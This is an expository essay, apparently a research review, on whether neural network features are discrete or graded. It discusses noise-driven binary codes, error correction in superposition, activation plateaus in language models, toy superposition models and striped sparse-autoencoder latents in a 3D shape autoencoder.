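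An on/off code is therefore best under both criteria when spikes are scarce. With more spikes, the best code is continuous under squared error, but only gains a few more levels under mutual information. In *Efficient population coding of sensory stimuli*, Shao, Meister and Gjorgjieva (2022) extended the mutual-information result to populations of neurons with response functions of any shape and several types of noise. They again found that discrete functions are best unless the noise is negligible.

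A population of on/off neurons can also represent a graded quantity almost continuously. Bethge and colleagues compared populations of N neurons that all encode the same signal. If the neurons have smooth tuning curves that span the whole range, the squared error falls no faster than 1/N, but with step functions it can fall as 1/N² or faster, because staggered thresholds divide the range into smaller intervals as neurons are added.

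Most measured tuning curves are smooth, as both groups acknowledge. Nikitin and colleagues suggest that experimenters may have used the wrong stimuli or time windows, or that sensory systems may not maximise information. To support their theory, they cite the nerve fibres that serve each sensory cell in the ear, which seem to fall into two or three groups with different thresholds. Bethge and colleagues cite a fly neuron whose responses are close to binary under natural conditions. These examples are suggestive but do not show that noise caused the discreteness.

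### Noise in an artificial network's code

Artificial networks allow a more direct test, because researchers can add the noise themselves. Salakhutdinov and Hinton did this in *Semantic Hashing* (2007) to obtain binary codes that a computer could use to look up similar documents. Their network compressed the counts of 2,000 common words into a small layer of sigmoid units and then reconstructed the counts. In a lecture also called *Semantic Hashing*, Hinton explained that without noise these units would operate in the middle of their range, where graded values carry more information about the document.

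To push each code unit's output towards 0 or 1, Salakhutdinov and Hinton added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4 to its input during the final stage of training. If the input without noise is 0, a typical disturbance of 4 in either direction moves the output to 0.018 or 0.982. If the input is 12, the same disturbance leaves the output above 0.999. Only large positive and large negative inputs therefore produce reliable outputs. After training, the activities of 128 code units on a set of newsgroup postings had moved close enough to 0 and 1 that they could be rounded. Salakhutdinov and Hinton also tried penalising intermediate values directly, but noise worked better.

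An earlier training stage had also pushed the values towards binary, by using units that were randomly on or off specifically to stop each from transmitting more than one bit. The sigmoid's limits were essential too, because noise favours on/off values only if something limits how large the values can become. A ReLU has no upper limit, so a network could overcome fixed noise by multiplying its values by 100 and still keep all the gradations. Even with the sigmoid, Salakhutdinov and Hinton assumed that very small differences in a unit's output would not affect the rest of the network. Otherwise the difference between inputs of 12 and 24 could still carry graded information.

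*Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) studies networks whose discrete code comes from the design of one layer rather than from noise. Units in this layer compete in groups, and only the winner in each group stays active. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, training on enough different tasks makes the layer recover the categories that generated the data.

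In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a binary code in ordinary image classifiers. They recorded only whether each neuron's output in the last hidden layer was positive or negative, and classified each image by the training images with the most similar signs. In networks that were wide and deep enough, this was about as accurate as the full network. They also replaced the size of every output in every layer with a random number while keeping its sign. Residual networks, in which each block's input is also added to its output, kept 93–95% accuracy. Flipping 20% of the signs reduced accuracy to chance.

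This is weaker evidence for on/off features than it appears, because many signs together can encode a continuous direction. The share of random planes through zero that separate two vectors is proportional to the angle between them, so a thousand planes give a good estimate of that angle. We would therefore expect signs to match full accuracy in wide networks even if the underlying representation were continuous.

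If a layer's outputs are normally distributed around zero, randomising their sizes leaves a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.64 to the original, and flipping 20% of the signs leaves a similar 0.60. But Göring and colleagues restored the correct signs at every later layer after randomising the sizes, whereas they let the effects of flipped signs accumulate. They describe this asymmetry as deliberate, since they wanted to know what the signs alone could support. The experiment therefore does not show whether a network could preserve its own signs under noise. In plain feedforward networks, randomising the sizes reduced performance by 32 to 36 percentage points with three of the four activation functions, even with the signs restored.

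### Do these results apply to features?

Interference differs from the noise in Smith's channel mainly because its strength varies. Smith's noise has a fixed strength, so a sender loses nothing by using the extreme values. Interference grows with the features' own values, and each feature adds to its variance in proportion to the square of its value. This penalizes large values much as an average-power limit does, which makes the problem closer to Shannon's than to Smith's and weakens the case for on/off values. The shape of the noise matters less, because a sum of many small false signals is roughly normal and later researchers extended Smith's result to a wide class of noise distributions. Decoding over several layers, if it removes some of the interference, would also make more levels useful.

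Normalisation also weakens the case. Language models typically rescale each activation vector to a roughly fixed length before a layer processes it, which limits the vector as a whole rather than each feature. Dytso and colleagues (2018) analysed this kind of limit for an n-dimensional vector with independent Gaussian noise in every coordinate. They found that the best input is spread evenly over one or more concentric spheres. For large n, a single sphere is best if the maximum length is at most about 1.86√n noise standard deviations. Only the vector's length is then discrete, while its direction varies continuously. Each coordinate of a random point on a high-dimensional sphere is also close to normally distributed, as in Shannon's result.

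This removes one reason to expect on/off features, but it is not evidence against them, because combinations of on/off features can also produce a vast number of vectors of similar length, scattered over a sphere. Smith's result is more relevant to the parts of a network that do have a peak limit, such as attention shares, which cannot exceed 1.

Training on prediction also differs from maximising capacity. Smith's two-value code uses each value half the time, but the data determine how often a feature is present, and most features are rare. Prediction loss depends on which values a layer confuses. If a feature changes the scores of possible next tokens in proportion to its value, small errors in that value raise a well-calibrated model's loss roughly in proportion to the square of the error. Bethge and colleagues' criterion is therefore closer to a language model's prediction loss than mutual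 information is.

This calculation compares two codes by their mean squared error under Gaussian noise. Suppose a quantity is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the sender can transmit values between −A and A, in units of the noise's standard deviation. One code sends only the quantity's sign, as −A or A, and the other sends A times the quantity. The receiver estimates the quantity by multiplying its reading by the constant that minimizes this error. As a baseline, always guessing zero gives a mean squared error of 0.333.

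| A | Error of the on/off code | Error of the proportional code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.208 | 0.250 |
| 2.24 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.086 | 0.010 |

The on/off code is better under strong noise but much worse under weak noise, because it transmits only the sign. When later layers use a quantity in a graded way, prediction loss therefore gives less reason to expect on/off values unless interference is severe. A property with only two possible states, such as singular or plural, has no gradations to lose. If both states are equally likely and the feature has a peak limit, sending the two extreme values gives the fewest errors at any noise level.

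## Can a deep network restore features to on or off as it computes?

The codes compared so far carry a value across one noisy step, but a language model has dozens of layers, and each can add its own error. If the errors are independent, their variances add. With a standard deviation of 0.1 per layer, the total error after 30 layers has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √30, or about 0.55. If a final layer then rounds the feature to 0 or 1, with a threshold at 0.5, the result is wrong nearly one time in five.

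Suppose instead that every layer applies the threshold and passes on exactly 0 or 1. The value then flips only if the noise in a single layer exceeds 0.5, which is five standard deviations. The chance of that is about 3 in 10 million per layer, or about 9 in a million over all 30 layers. Digital electronics depends on the same principle, since each logic gate restores its output to one of two voltages.

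### A threshold made from two ReLUs

The ramp made earlier from two ReLUs can serve as an approximate threshold:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.75)

This function is 0 up to x = 0.25 and 1 from x = 0.75, with a slope of 2 in between. It removes errors smaller than 0.25 completely. On the ramp it doubles the distance from 0.5, so errors between 0.25 and 0.5 shrink and larger ones grow. Applying it several times without new noise gives:

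| Input | After one layer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The repair is less reliable than an ideal threshold because error left over from one layer can combine with the noise of the next. With noise of 0.1 per layer, the chance that a value flips is roughly 7 in a million per layer, about 25 times the rate for an ideal threshold. Over 30 layers, the chance is still only about 0.02%.

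The table also shows why this repair doesn't work for a graded feature. If 0.4 and 0.6 are both correct values, three layers replace them with 0 and 1. No other function would do better, because restoration needs a known set of levels with gaps between them. Without those gaps, an input of 0.6 could be correct, or it could be 0.5 with an error of 0.1.

A feature can have more than two levels, but the gaps between levels shrink quickly as more are added. With levels at 0, 0.5 and 1 and the same noise, a value at the middle level ends up on the wrong level about once in 80 layers, so about three in ten such values go wrong over 30 layers. A network could instead spread a graded quantity over several on/off features, like the populations of on/off neurons described earlier, and restore each one separately.

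### Computing with more features than neurons

Errors can grow much faster when layers compute with features instead of only passing them on. For example, if a neuron computes "x and y" as ReLU(x + y − 1) and both inputs are 1.1 instead of 1, the output is 1.2, so the error doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. At that rate, an error of 0.01 exceeds 0.5 after six layers.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues studied this problem for networks that both store and compute features in superposition. Their basic task starts with m on/off features, of which at most s are on at once. The network must compute the AND of every pair, so 1,000 features give 499,500 outputs. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair.

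Their construction shares neurons between pairs of features. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it responds only if at least two features in its subset are on. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both A and B gives a reading of "A and B". Suppose each feature is in a tenth of the subsets. If only A and B are on, all the neurons in this average respond, and the reading is 1. If only A and a third feature C are on, the reading should be 0, but the tenth of these neurons that contain C still respond, so it is 0.1. Wider layers reduce this error by allowing smaller overlaps between subsets.

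The abstract gives the number of neurons as about m^(2/3) when the inputs are in superposition, which would be 100 neurons for 1,000 features. The theorem for a single layer gives √m instead, and the theorem for deep networks gives m^(2/3) again. All these figures leave out powers of log m. In the simplest case, where each input has its own coordinate, the proof sketch has a factor of (log m)⁸. With natural logarithms, this is about five million for 1,000 features, ten times the number of pairs of features. The theorems therefore describe how the width grows with m but do not imply that 100 neurons would be enough.

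Hänni and colleagues note that small reading errors could grow exponentially with depth when the outputs feed further layers of ANDs, so they insert an error-correction layer after each computing layer. If a layer of width d stores up to about d^1.5 on/off features, with interference of at most about 1/√d, the correction layer returns the same on/off values with much less interference. A network that alternates the two kinds of layer can reproduce a logical circuit with L layers of gates, using 2L layers of width about m^(2/3)·s². It matches the circuit on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which the circuit stays sparse.

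This proof shows that restoration is possible in superposition if every feature is 0 or 1 and few are on at once. Hänni and colleagues say that continuous features, or discrete ones with more than two values, may well be common in real networks, and that it is an open question whether even a significant fraction of features are sparse. They also prove that one can approximately read off the AND of any pair of features from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. Finding a direction for "A and B" in a trained model is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

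Restoration and computation require extra width. Shi and colleagues review a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit for certain families of sparse Boolean tasks. A fixed-depth network that can compute every task in such a family needs more width than a layer that only stores the tasks' outputs.

### Boolean codes in small trained networks

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) asked whether gradient descent finds constructions like these. They trained small networks, most with a single hidden layer, to evaluate logical formulas such as "(x₃ and x₆) or (x₂ and x₄)". They looked for structure in the signs of the weights, without examining activations or training an SAE.

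The trained networks used a method called *feature channel coding*. Each computed feature has a code, which is a set of neurons. The weights send the feature's inputs to all the neurons in its code, and each of these neurons computes the same AND. For example, "x₃ and x₆" might use neurons 4 and 10. Other features share one of these neurons but rarely both, so the overlaps cause little interference. These patterns appeared in the trained weights much more often than chance would predict, and they developed gradually from random weights during training. When the formulas became too long for the codes to fit, accuracy broke down, and the networks did not seem to learn another method.

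The values in these networks were real numbers rather than strictly binary, and Adler and colleagues describe the computation as *soft Boolean logic*. A neuron computes ReLU(x + y − b), with b large enough that the output is zero when the AND of x and y is false. This restores "off" to exactly zero but leaves "on" graded. With b = 1, inputs of 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.7, and inputs of 1 and 1 give 1. To restore "on" as well, the network needs an upper limit, like the one the second ReLU provides in the threshold above.

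The tasks also had Boolean inputs and answers, so it is not surprising that the networks learned a Boolean method. Most of these networks had only one hidden layer, so they did not need to stop errors from accumulating. Adler and colleagues suggest that soft Boolean logic may be central to many more complex computations, but they call this speculative.

### Plateaus in language models

If a language model restores its features, it should correct small changes to an early layer's activation vector before they reach the output. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested this on GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 12-layer language model from 2019, in the interim report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They rotated the activation vector after the first layer, at the last position of a ten-token text, towards random directions without changing its length. They measured how much this changed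 the model's next-token probabilities.

The probabilities hardly changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. This flat range is called an *activation plateau*. When the rotation started from a random vector with the same average and spread as real activations, the output began to change immediately. This comparison is useful because the KL divergence, which measures the change, always starts out flat. It is zero for identical predictions and grows with the square of a small difference. Heimersheim and Mendel report that the effect also appears in the distance between late-layer activations, which does not automatically start out flat.

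They also reported that the output changed sooner when they moved a vector towards another real activation vector than towards a random one. This is expected if each feature has its own threshold, because the difference between two real vectors is concentrated in fewer features. But Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pointed out that moving towards another vector also subtracts the original one, which has a large effect by itself. When they instead used the difference between two unrelated vectors, on about two million tokens, real and randomly generated vectors had almost the same effect, though the plateaus appeared again. Heimersheim added a note to the earlier report saying that he was less confident in this part of it.

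The stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found between pairs of prompts are plateaus of the same kind. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, they tested OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The jump from one region to the next was sharper in larger models. In the smallest Qwen2 model, a single jump typically coincided with hundreds or thousands of sign changes among the last layer's gating units, so one neuron's threshold cannot explain it.

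Their examples suggest that the flat regions depend on meaning or grammar. The output jumped between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text ending in "was in", but changed almost evenly between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". In a larger sample from the smallest model, however, the pairs of texts with the gentlest changes consistently ended in the same token, and those with the sharpest changes ended in different tokens. Just after the first layer, a vector probably still represents mostly its own token, so the jumps may reflect the gaps between tokens rather than the model restoring features it has computed. When Janiak and colleagues changed the vectors after the seventh layer of another Qwen2 model, the output changed more smoothly but still had a clear jump.

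### Does each feature have its own threshold?

A plateau could be a property of the whole activation vector instead of separate features. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, tests this by comparing a push along one candidate feature direction with a push split evenly between two perpendicular ones. If each feature has its own threshold, the split push must be √2 ≈ 1.41 times as large to leave the plateau, because each feature receives 71% of it. If only the total size matters, a split push of the same size as the single push is enough, after adjusting for how sensitive each direction is.

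They summarise the result with an exponent p. The model leaves the plateau when |x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ = 1, where x and y are the pushes along the two directions, each divided by the push that would be enough alone. With p = 2, only the total size of the push matters, while a very large p means each direction has its own threshold. They changed vectors at the second layer and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer, on 30 short texts. The median exponents in Gemma-2-9B were as follows.

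| Type of direction | Median p |
|---|---|
| Contrast between prompts ("He ran home" and "She ran home") | 2.30 |
| Common SAE latents | 2.19 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.16 |
| Random directions | 2.02 |
| Differences between randomly paired real vectors | 2.02 |
| Directions of greatest variation in the vectors | 1.97 |

The result for contrast directions held in five other models. Rotating those directions away from the candidates lowered p steadily from 2.4 to 2. This is better evidence than the 2024 comparison because the controls include differences between real activation vectors.

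The effect is small, however. An exponent of 2.3 means the split push has to be about 5% larger, compared with 41% for fully separate thresholds. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true exponent is probably higher, because their candidate directions only approximate the model's features. They checked this on a toy network that Dmitry Vaintrob proposed in January 2026. The network removes noise from 4 to 16 times as many on/off features as it has neurons. The exponent was between 3 and 3.4 along the true feature directions, and between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

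Even a large exponent p would not show that features are restored to on or off, because a response that grew with the cube of each feature's value would give a p of 3 without any threshold. The exponent is evidence that some directions have a special role, so it supports features being discrete in direction more than in value. Preliminary attempts to find features by maximising p also found directions that did not otherwise behave like features.

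### Other explanations for plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel kept the vector's length constant, so normalisation cannot have caused the plateau in GPT-2 small by cancelling changes in length. Normalisation does affect straight-line moves between two vectors, because the vector is shortest in the middle and its direction changes fastest there. If the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, this makes the steepest part of the curve about 1.3 times as steep as a straight line, but Janiak and colleagues found pairs with a slope of more than 10. A version of GPT-2 Large fine-tuned to work without normalisation has almost the same plateaus as the original.

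Saturation is harder to rule out. If the output depends on a sigmoid of some score, a single saturating function late in the model could make the curve flat at both ends and steep in the middle without any repair. However, the plateaus become more pronounced as more layers lie between the change and the measurement, as expected if layers repeatedly repair the feature. For example, applying the two-ReLU threshold twice narrows its ramp from 0.5 to 0.25, and a third application narrows it to 0.125. In GPT-2 Large, holding the outputs of the MLP blocks (which apply weights and a non-linearity at each position separately) fixed removes the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed makes little difference. But a series of mildly saturating layers would sharpen the curve in the same way, whether or not training produced them to correct errors.

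Plateaus may not require superposition either. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's report argued that a model would have plateaus if it behaved correctly and represented features linearly. The reply was that explaining the results still requires some form of error correction, though not necessarily the kind that superposition requires.

Another possibility is that models map unfamiliar vectors back towards familiar ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that real activation vectors may lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and that later layers could remove changes that lead off it. This also works for continuous features. If a quantity is represented along a curve, a layer can remove errors that point away from the curve, but not errors along it. Random directions in a high-dimensional space point almost entirely away from any given curve, so a plateau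 in random directions is compatible with continuous features.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, provide some evidence that familiarity matters. They built artificial activation vectors from SAE latents, moved them towards random activation vectors, and recorded when the distance at layer 11 passed a fixed limit. Across 1,000 tests per type of vector, the artificial vectors lacked the plateaus of real ones, even with latents chosen to match the sparsity and similarities found in real vectors. If plateaus came only from a separate threshold on each feature, and latents matched the model's features, the artificial vectors should have had plateaus too. So either latents match the features poorly, or a plateau depends on which features occur together.

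### Skip connections

In the networks of Hänni and colleagues, each layer's output replaces the previous activation vector, so a correction layer can discard old errors. Language models have *skip connections*, which add each layer's output to its input. The running total, called the *residual stream*, carries old errors forward.

To restore a feature in the residual stream, a layer has to add the difference between the corrected value and the current one. It must add −0.1 to change 0.1 to 0, and 0.1 to change 0.9 to 1. Two ReLUs are no longer enough, because the layer also has to subtract the current value, and it would have to do this for far more features than it has neurons. The theorem on error correction does not cover this case.

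A network can use fewer resources by leaving the errors in the stream and filtering them out when each layer reads from it. Each layer applies its own thresholds, computes with the cleaned values and writes its results in new directions. The stored vector remains noisy and graded, but later layers respond to it in discrete steps. In the terms used earlier, the features would be discrete in effect but not in value.

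Skip connections also reduce the need for restoration. A layer can read a feature written 20 layers earlier directly from the residual stream, so the layers in between do not have to copy it. Interference from overlapping directions stays the same as long as the same features remain active, and only errors in what the layers write accumulate. The figure of 0.55 after 30 layers is therefore closer to a worst case for stored features. The need for restoration is greatest in long chains of computation, where each step uses the result of the one before.

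A direct test would change the value of a feature that is already active. Existing perturbation experiments mostly push an activation vector in directions unrelated to the input text, so they mainly test whether inactive features stay off, and a ReLU with a negative bias is enough to keep them off. If a model also restores active features to "on", changing a feature's value from 1 to 0.8 or 1.2 should have almost no effect on later layers, while lowering it below some threshold should remove nearly all of the feature's effect.

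## How might gradient descent make features discrete?

A network can benefit from a code that works well under noise only if training finds that code. Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss at the current weights, so it may never reach the best code. It may also produce discrete features for reasons unrelated to noise. In small networks with known features, we can compare the best code with the one that training reaches.

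### Directions that appear all at once

In a 2022 experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to store two features in a single dimension. Such a network can represent one feature and drop the other, or it can represent both in opposite directions. Using opposite directions works well when only one feature is active, but when both are active they partly cancel.

A short calculation shows when each option is better. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, its value is then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and errors on both features count equally. The average squared error is

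- p/3 − p²/4 if the network drops one feature and always outputs that feature's average value
- p²/3 if the two features have opposite directions

The two errors are equal at p = 4/7, or about 0.57. Dropping one feature is better when the features are active more often than that, and storing both is better when they are active less often. As p falls just below 4/7, the second feature's direction jumps from length 0 to length 1, although the data have hardly changed. If errors on the second feature count only a tenth as much, the switch happens at p = 0.16. Elhage and colleagues found similarly sharp boundaries when they trained networks across a range of sparsities and importances.

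The jump determines whether a direction exists, but the values of a stored feature remain graded.

In larger toy networks, the stored directions settled into regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured this with each feature's *dimensionality*, the fraction of a dimension it occupies. For directions of length 1, it is one divided by the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with all stored directions, including its own. A feature in an opposite pair has a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. A feature in a pentagon has a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.65 + 0.65) = 2/5.

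With 400 identical features in 30 dimensions, the features' dimensionalities clustered at a few fractions: 3/4 (tetrahedra), 2/3 (triangles), 1/2 (opposite pairs), 2/5 (pentagons) and 3/8 (square antiprisms, which are like cubes with one face twisted). As one feature in a pentagon became rarer, the pentagon deformed gradually until the rare feature abruptly lost its direction and the other four formed two opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this tidy geometry was at least partly peculiar to their toy model.

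### Do the regular shapes survive in larger systems?

Later theory explains part of the pattern. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions. In nearly all of them, the features' dimensionalities summed to nearly the number of available dimensions. They proved that if the total matches exactly, the features split into groups that occupy mutually perpendicular subspaces. Within each group, the directions are spread evenly, meaning the sum of their squared projections onto a line is the same for every line in the subspace. The triangles, pentagons and antiprisms of the earlier work all meet this condition.

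The condition does not always determine how features are arranged. For example, if two perpendicular pairs of directions lie in the same plane, all four features have a dimensionality of 1/2 whatever the angle between the pairs, so a fixed fraction allows a continuous range of arrangements. Random directions also use nearly all the capacity when features far outnumber dimensions. By the definition above, 1,024 random directions would use about 99% of the capacity of 16 dimensions, but only 67% of the capacity of 512. Near-full use of capacity therefore helps distinguish learned arrangements from random ones mainly in wider networks. Ivanov and colleagues hypothesise that gradient descent keeps these arrangements stable, but they verified full use of capacity only in toy models.

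*Emergent phases of superposition* examines toy networks with 10,000 features, of which 50 are active on average. All the features are equally frequent and important, yet in narrow networks they split into two groups, one with directions of appreciable length and the other with directions of almost zero length. Representing one more feature adds interference, while dropping it adds a fixed error, so a narrow network has a lower error if it represents some features properly than if it represents all of them faintly.

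As the network gets wider, it represents more features, until every feature has a direction. The share of features represented rises continuously, even though each feature is either clearly represented or not. The paper's theory treats interference as random noise, without any regular shapes, and predicts the networks' loss well. The paper associates those shapes with systems that have only a few dimensions and a few active features. The all-or-nothing presence of a direction therefore seems more likely to carry over to large models than the exact fractions.

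### Jumps during training

Elhage and colleagues also tracked each feature's dimensionality as the toy networks trained. It stayed near one value for a while and then moved quickly to another. Some features swapped values. The loss fell suddenly at the same moments, so they suspected that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) explained some of these jumps in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. They studied networks with two dimensions and one active feature at a time, and proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of the loss, where its slope is zero. Gradient descent slows down near such a point, so the loss stays level until the weights move away towards a better arrangement, and then it drops.

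With six features, for example, the network can arrange five of them as a pentagon and drop the sixth, with a loss of 0.069, or arrange all six as a hexagon, with a loss of 0.048. The pentagon is simpler because the dropped feature's two weights and bias can change slightly without affecting the loss, whereas the hexagon constrains these three numbers too. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, training tended to move from simple arrangements with high loss to more complex ones with low loss.

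This step-by-step pattern may depend on the set-up. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), networks without superposition learned features one after another, in descending order of importance. When a random embedding put the features in superposition, the networks learned all 1,024 in parallel. Even a feature that forms suddenly can still have graded values afterwards, so explaining on/off values requires an argument about how training treats strong and weak cases of the same feature.

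### Strong cases shape a feature's direction

Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, offer such an argument. It starts from the activation vector a as a sum of feature directions dⱼ, each multiplied by its value vⱼ. Both the values and the directions depend on the network's weights. If training changes a weight w slightly, the product rule gives the resulting change in the activation vector:

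∂a/∂w = Σⱼ (∂vⱼ/∂w · dⱼ + vⱼ · ∂dⱼ/∂w)

The first term describes a change in feature j's value on the current input. The second describes a change in the feature's direction, multiplied by the feature's value. Other things being equal, an input on which the feature has value 0.9 therefore influences the direction nine times as much as one on which it has value 0.1.

Miao and colleagues imagine a feature whose value rises steadily as a point moves along an axis. Points at the far end, where the feature is strongest, shape its direction most. At the near end, the feature is weak, and stronger features dominate the update. The researchers suspect that the direction eventually describes only the region where the feature was strongest, so a feature for "how far along" becomes a feature for "in this region". They don't think interference is a sufficient explanation, because networks mostly put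 rare and unimportant features in superposition, while position matters for every input.

For example, suppose a feature has value 0.9 on half the inputs and 0.1 on the other half, and the best direction differs between the two halves. The single direction with the smallest squared error is then a weighted average, with about 99% of the weight on the strong half's direction and 1% on the weak half's. The weights depend on the square of the feature's value because a weak feature also contributes less to the activation vector.

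But this example assumes that the strong and weak cases need different directions. If they need the same direction, it doesn't matter that the weak cases have little influence. A linear network with one hidden unit, trained on points along a line, follows the same formula and still learns to represent position as a graded value, so the formula alone cannot explain discreteness. The argument also needs a reason why nearby and distant points would conflict, and a second feature that handles the neglected cases.

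Whether a weight change counts as a change in a feature's value or in its direction also depends partly on how we decompose the activations into features. A network like this stores no explicit list of directions, and when features outnumber dimensions, more than one set of directions can produce the same activation vectors.

### Striped features in a model of 3D shapes

Miao and colleagues looked for such features in Dora-VAE, a network that compresses and reconstructs three-dimensional shapes. It samples points from an object, selects 4,096 well-spaced ones and produces an activation vector of 64 numbers for each. A decoder uses these vectors to predict which locations the object occupies. The researchers ran about 53,000 objects through the network and trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 latents on the resulting vectors. About 8 latents were active on each vector.

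A language model reads discrete tokens, so any discrete features inside it might only reflect its input. Dora-VAE has no vocabulary, and a point's position is continuous, so the model could represent it with three graded features, one per axis. If it uses separate on/off features for position instead, discrete input cannot be the only cause. However, part of the task is discrete, because a location is either occupied or empty.

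Miao and colleagues coloured each point of an object by how strongly a latent was active there. Most latents were active in stripes (regions along a single axis), and some in several stripes at once. A high activation therefore seemed to mean that a point was in a particular region rather than further along the axis.

Editing the activation vectors changed where parts of an object appeared. Latent 313 mainly marked the upper end of the vertical axis. As the researchers gradually removed it from a bench's activation vectors, pieces of the bench disappeared and came back nearer the middle. The pieces appeared directly in their final position rather than sliding there, and more of the shape became visible as the removal continued. In another object, replacing latent 363 with latent 426, which marked another region of that axis, raised a cobblestone path without changing its shape. These edits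 are good evidence that the decoder uses the latents' directions to place shapes.

### S-shaped loss curves

In the main experiment, Miao and colleagues gradually removed latents. For each object, they chose 16 latents, favouring those active at many points. They subtracted a fraction t of each latent's contribution from the original activation vectors, raising t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and measured the reconstruction error at each step. This gave 848,000 curves of error against t. The experiment is close to the direct test of restoration proposed earlier, because it weakens features that are already active.

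The curves were roughly S-shaped, with little change at first, a faster rise in the middle and a levelling off towards the end. They looked more like steps when the latent had more *impact*, meaning that removing it completely raised the error more. For high-impact latents, the error was intermediate over less of the curve's range, and the steepest part of the curve stood out more.

The flat start is weaker evidence than it looks because the measure is a squared error. If the decoder responded in proportion to the change, and its original reconstruction was nearly exact, the error would grow as the square of the fraction removed, so removing 20% of a latent would cause only 4% of the final error. The levelling off at the end is better evidence, because a proportional response would make the error rise fastest there.

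Miao and colleagues also recorded each curve's *transition point*, the value of t at which the error reaches half its final rise. For high-impact ablations, the transition points had a single peak near 0.5. They explain this peak using the first term of the gradient. The loss changes fastest near the transition, so they argue that training pushes values away most strongly there. If the "on" and "off" values end up about equally far from the transition on average, it lies halfway between them.

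When the researchers pooled the latents, low-impact ablations had two peaks, one on each side of the centre. Each latent alone had only one peak, which came either early or late.

They attribute these shifts to interference from other features. Suppose the decoder switches when a feature's value falls below 0.5, and the feature starts at 1. Without interference, the switch comes at t = 0.5. If other features subtract 0.2 from the value the decoder reads, the switch comes at t = 0.3, and if they add 0.2, it comes at t = 0.7. Miao and colleagues speculate that the network directs interference towards the features that matter least for the current object, which keeps the switch points of the important features near t = 0.5.

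To check whether SAE errors were responsible, they compared three possible predictors of the transition point. On average, the logarithm of the impact explained 18–19% of the variation that the other two did not. The corresponding figures were 4–6% for the latent's average value and about 2% for the share of points where it was active. The comparison makes two sources of error less likely, but it does not measure interference. Late transitions can occur without interference, because an error that grows as t² reaches half its final value at t = 0.71. A decoder that responds proportionally to weak latents would therefore produce transitions later than 0.5. Early transitions need another explanation, and interference is one possibility.

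### Could a continuous code look the same?

The stripes come from the SAE, which has to reconstruct each vector from about 8 latents. If Dora-VAE represents position along a continuous curve, the SAE may tile the curve, with each latent covering one stretch. Miao and colleagues cite the many possible tilings of position to explain a test in which they trained ten SAEs on different subsets of the data, aligned the dictionaries and measured the average similarity between paired latents.

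The similarity was low, and lower for larger dictionaries, but it would be almost the same for unrelated directions. If we take two sets of n random directions in 64 dimensions, pair them arbitrarily and rotate one set to fit the other as closely as possible, the average cosine similarity is about 0.85√(64/n).

| Latents in the SAE | Similarity reported (8 active) | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
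| 256 | 0.421 | 0.424 |
| 512 | 0.297 | 0.300 |
| 1,024 | 0.208 | 0.212 |

The agreement is so close that the alignment probably did not match corresponding latents. If so, we can't tell from the figures whether separate SAEs find the same stripes. Stripes that reappeared in every SAE would be evidence that the boundaries belong to Dora-VAE.

The input could also explain why the stripes repeat. Dora-VAE applies a *positional encoding* to its input points, which usually means replacing each coordinate with sines and cosines of several frequencies. Between x = 0 and x = 1, for example, the wave sin(4πx) exceeds 0.5 twice, from 0.04 to 0.21 and from 0.54 to 0.71. A latent that subtracts 0.5 from this wave and sets negative results to zero would therefore show two stripes, even though the wave is smooth. Miao and colleagues compare the stripes to a positional encoding but treat them as something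 the network learned on its own.

Noise may also make features discrete. Dora-VAE is a variational autoencoder, so its encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each of the 64 numbers, and the decoder receives a random sample. Training with this noise should make the decoder ignore small changes, which would flatten the start of the curves. The noise may also favour coarse values, as in Salakhutdinov and Hinton's document codes. But variational autoencoders usually penalise the squares of the means, which resembles a limit on average power rather than peak power, so the argument for on/off values is weaker here.

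The S-shape could also arise entirely in the decoder. Its attention layers use a softmax, which can act as a switch. Once a part of the object has vanished, removing more of the latent can add little error. The decoder also has some redundancy. When the researchers removed part of a bush, the decoder still reconstructed the area accurately from the remaining vectors. Each of these would make a graded feature's effect on the output look discrete. The evidence that the values themselves are on or off comes mainly from the coloured plots.

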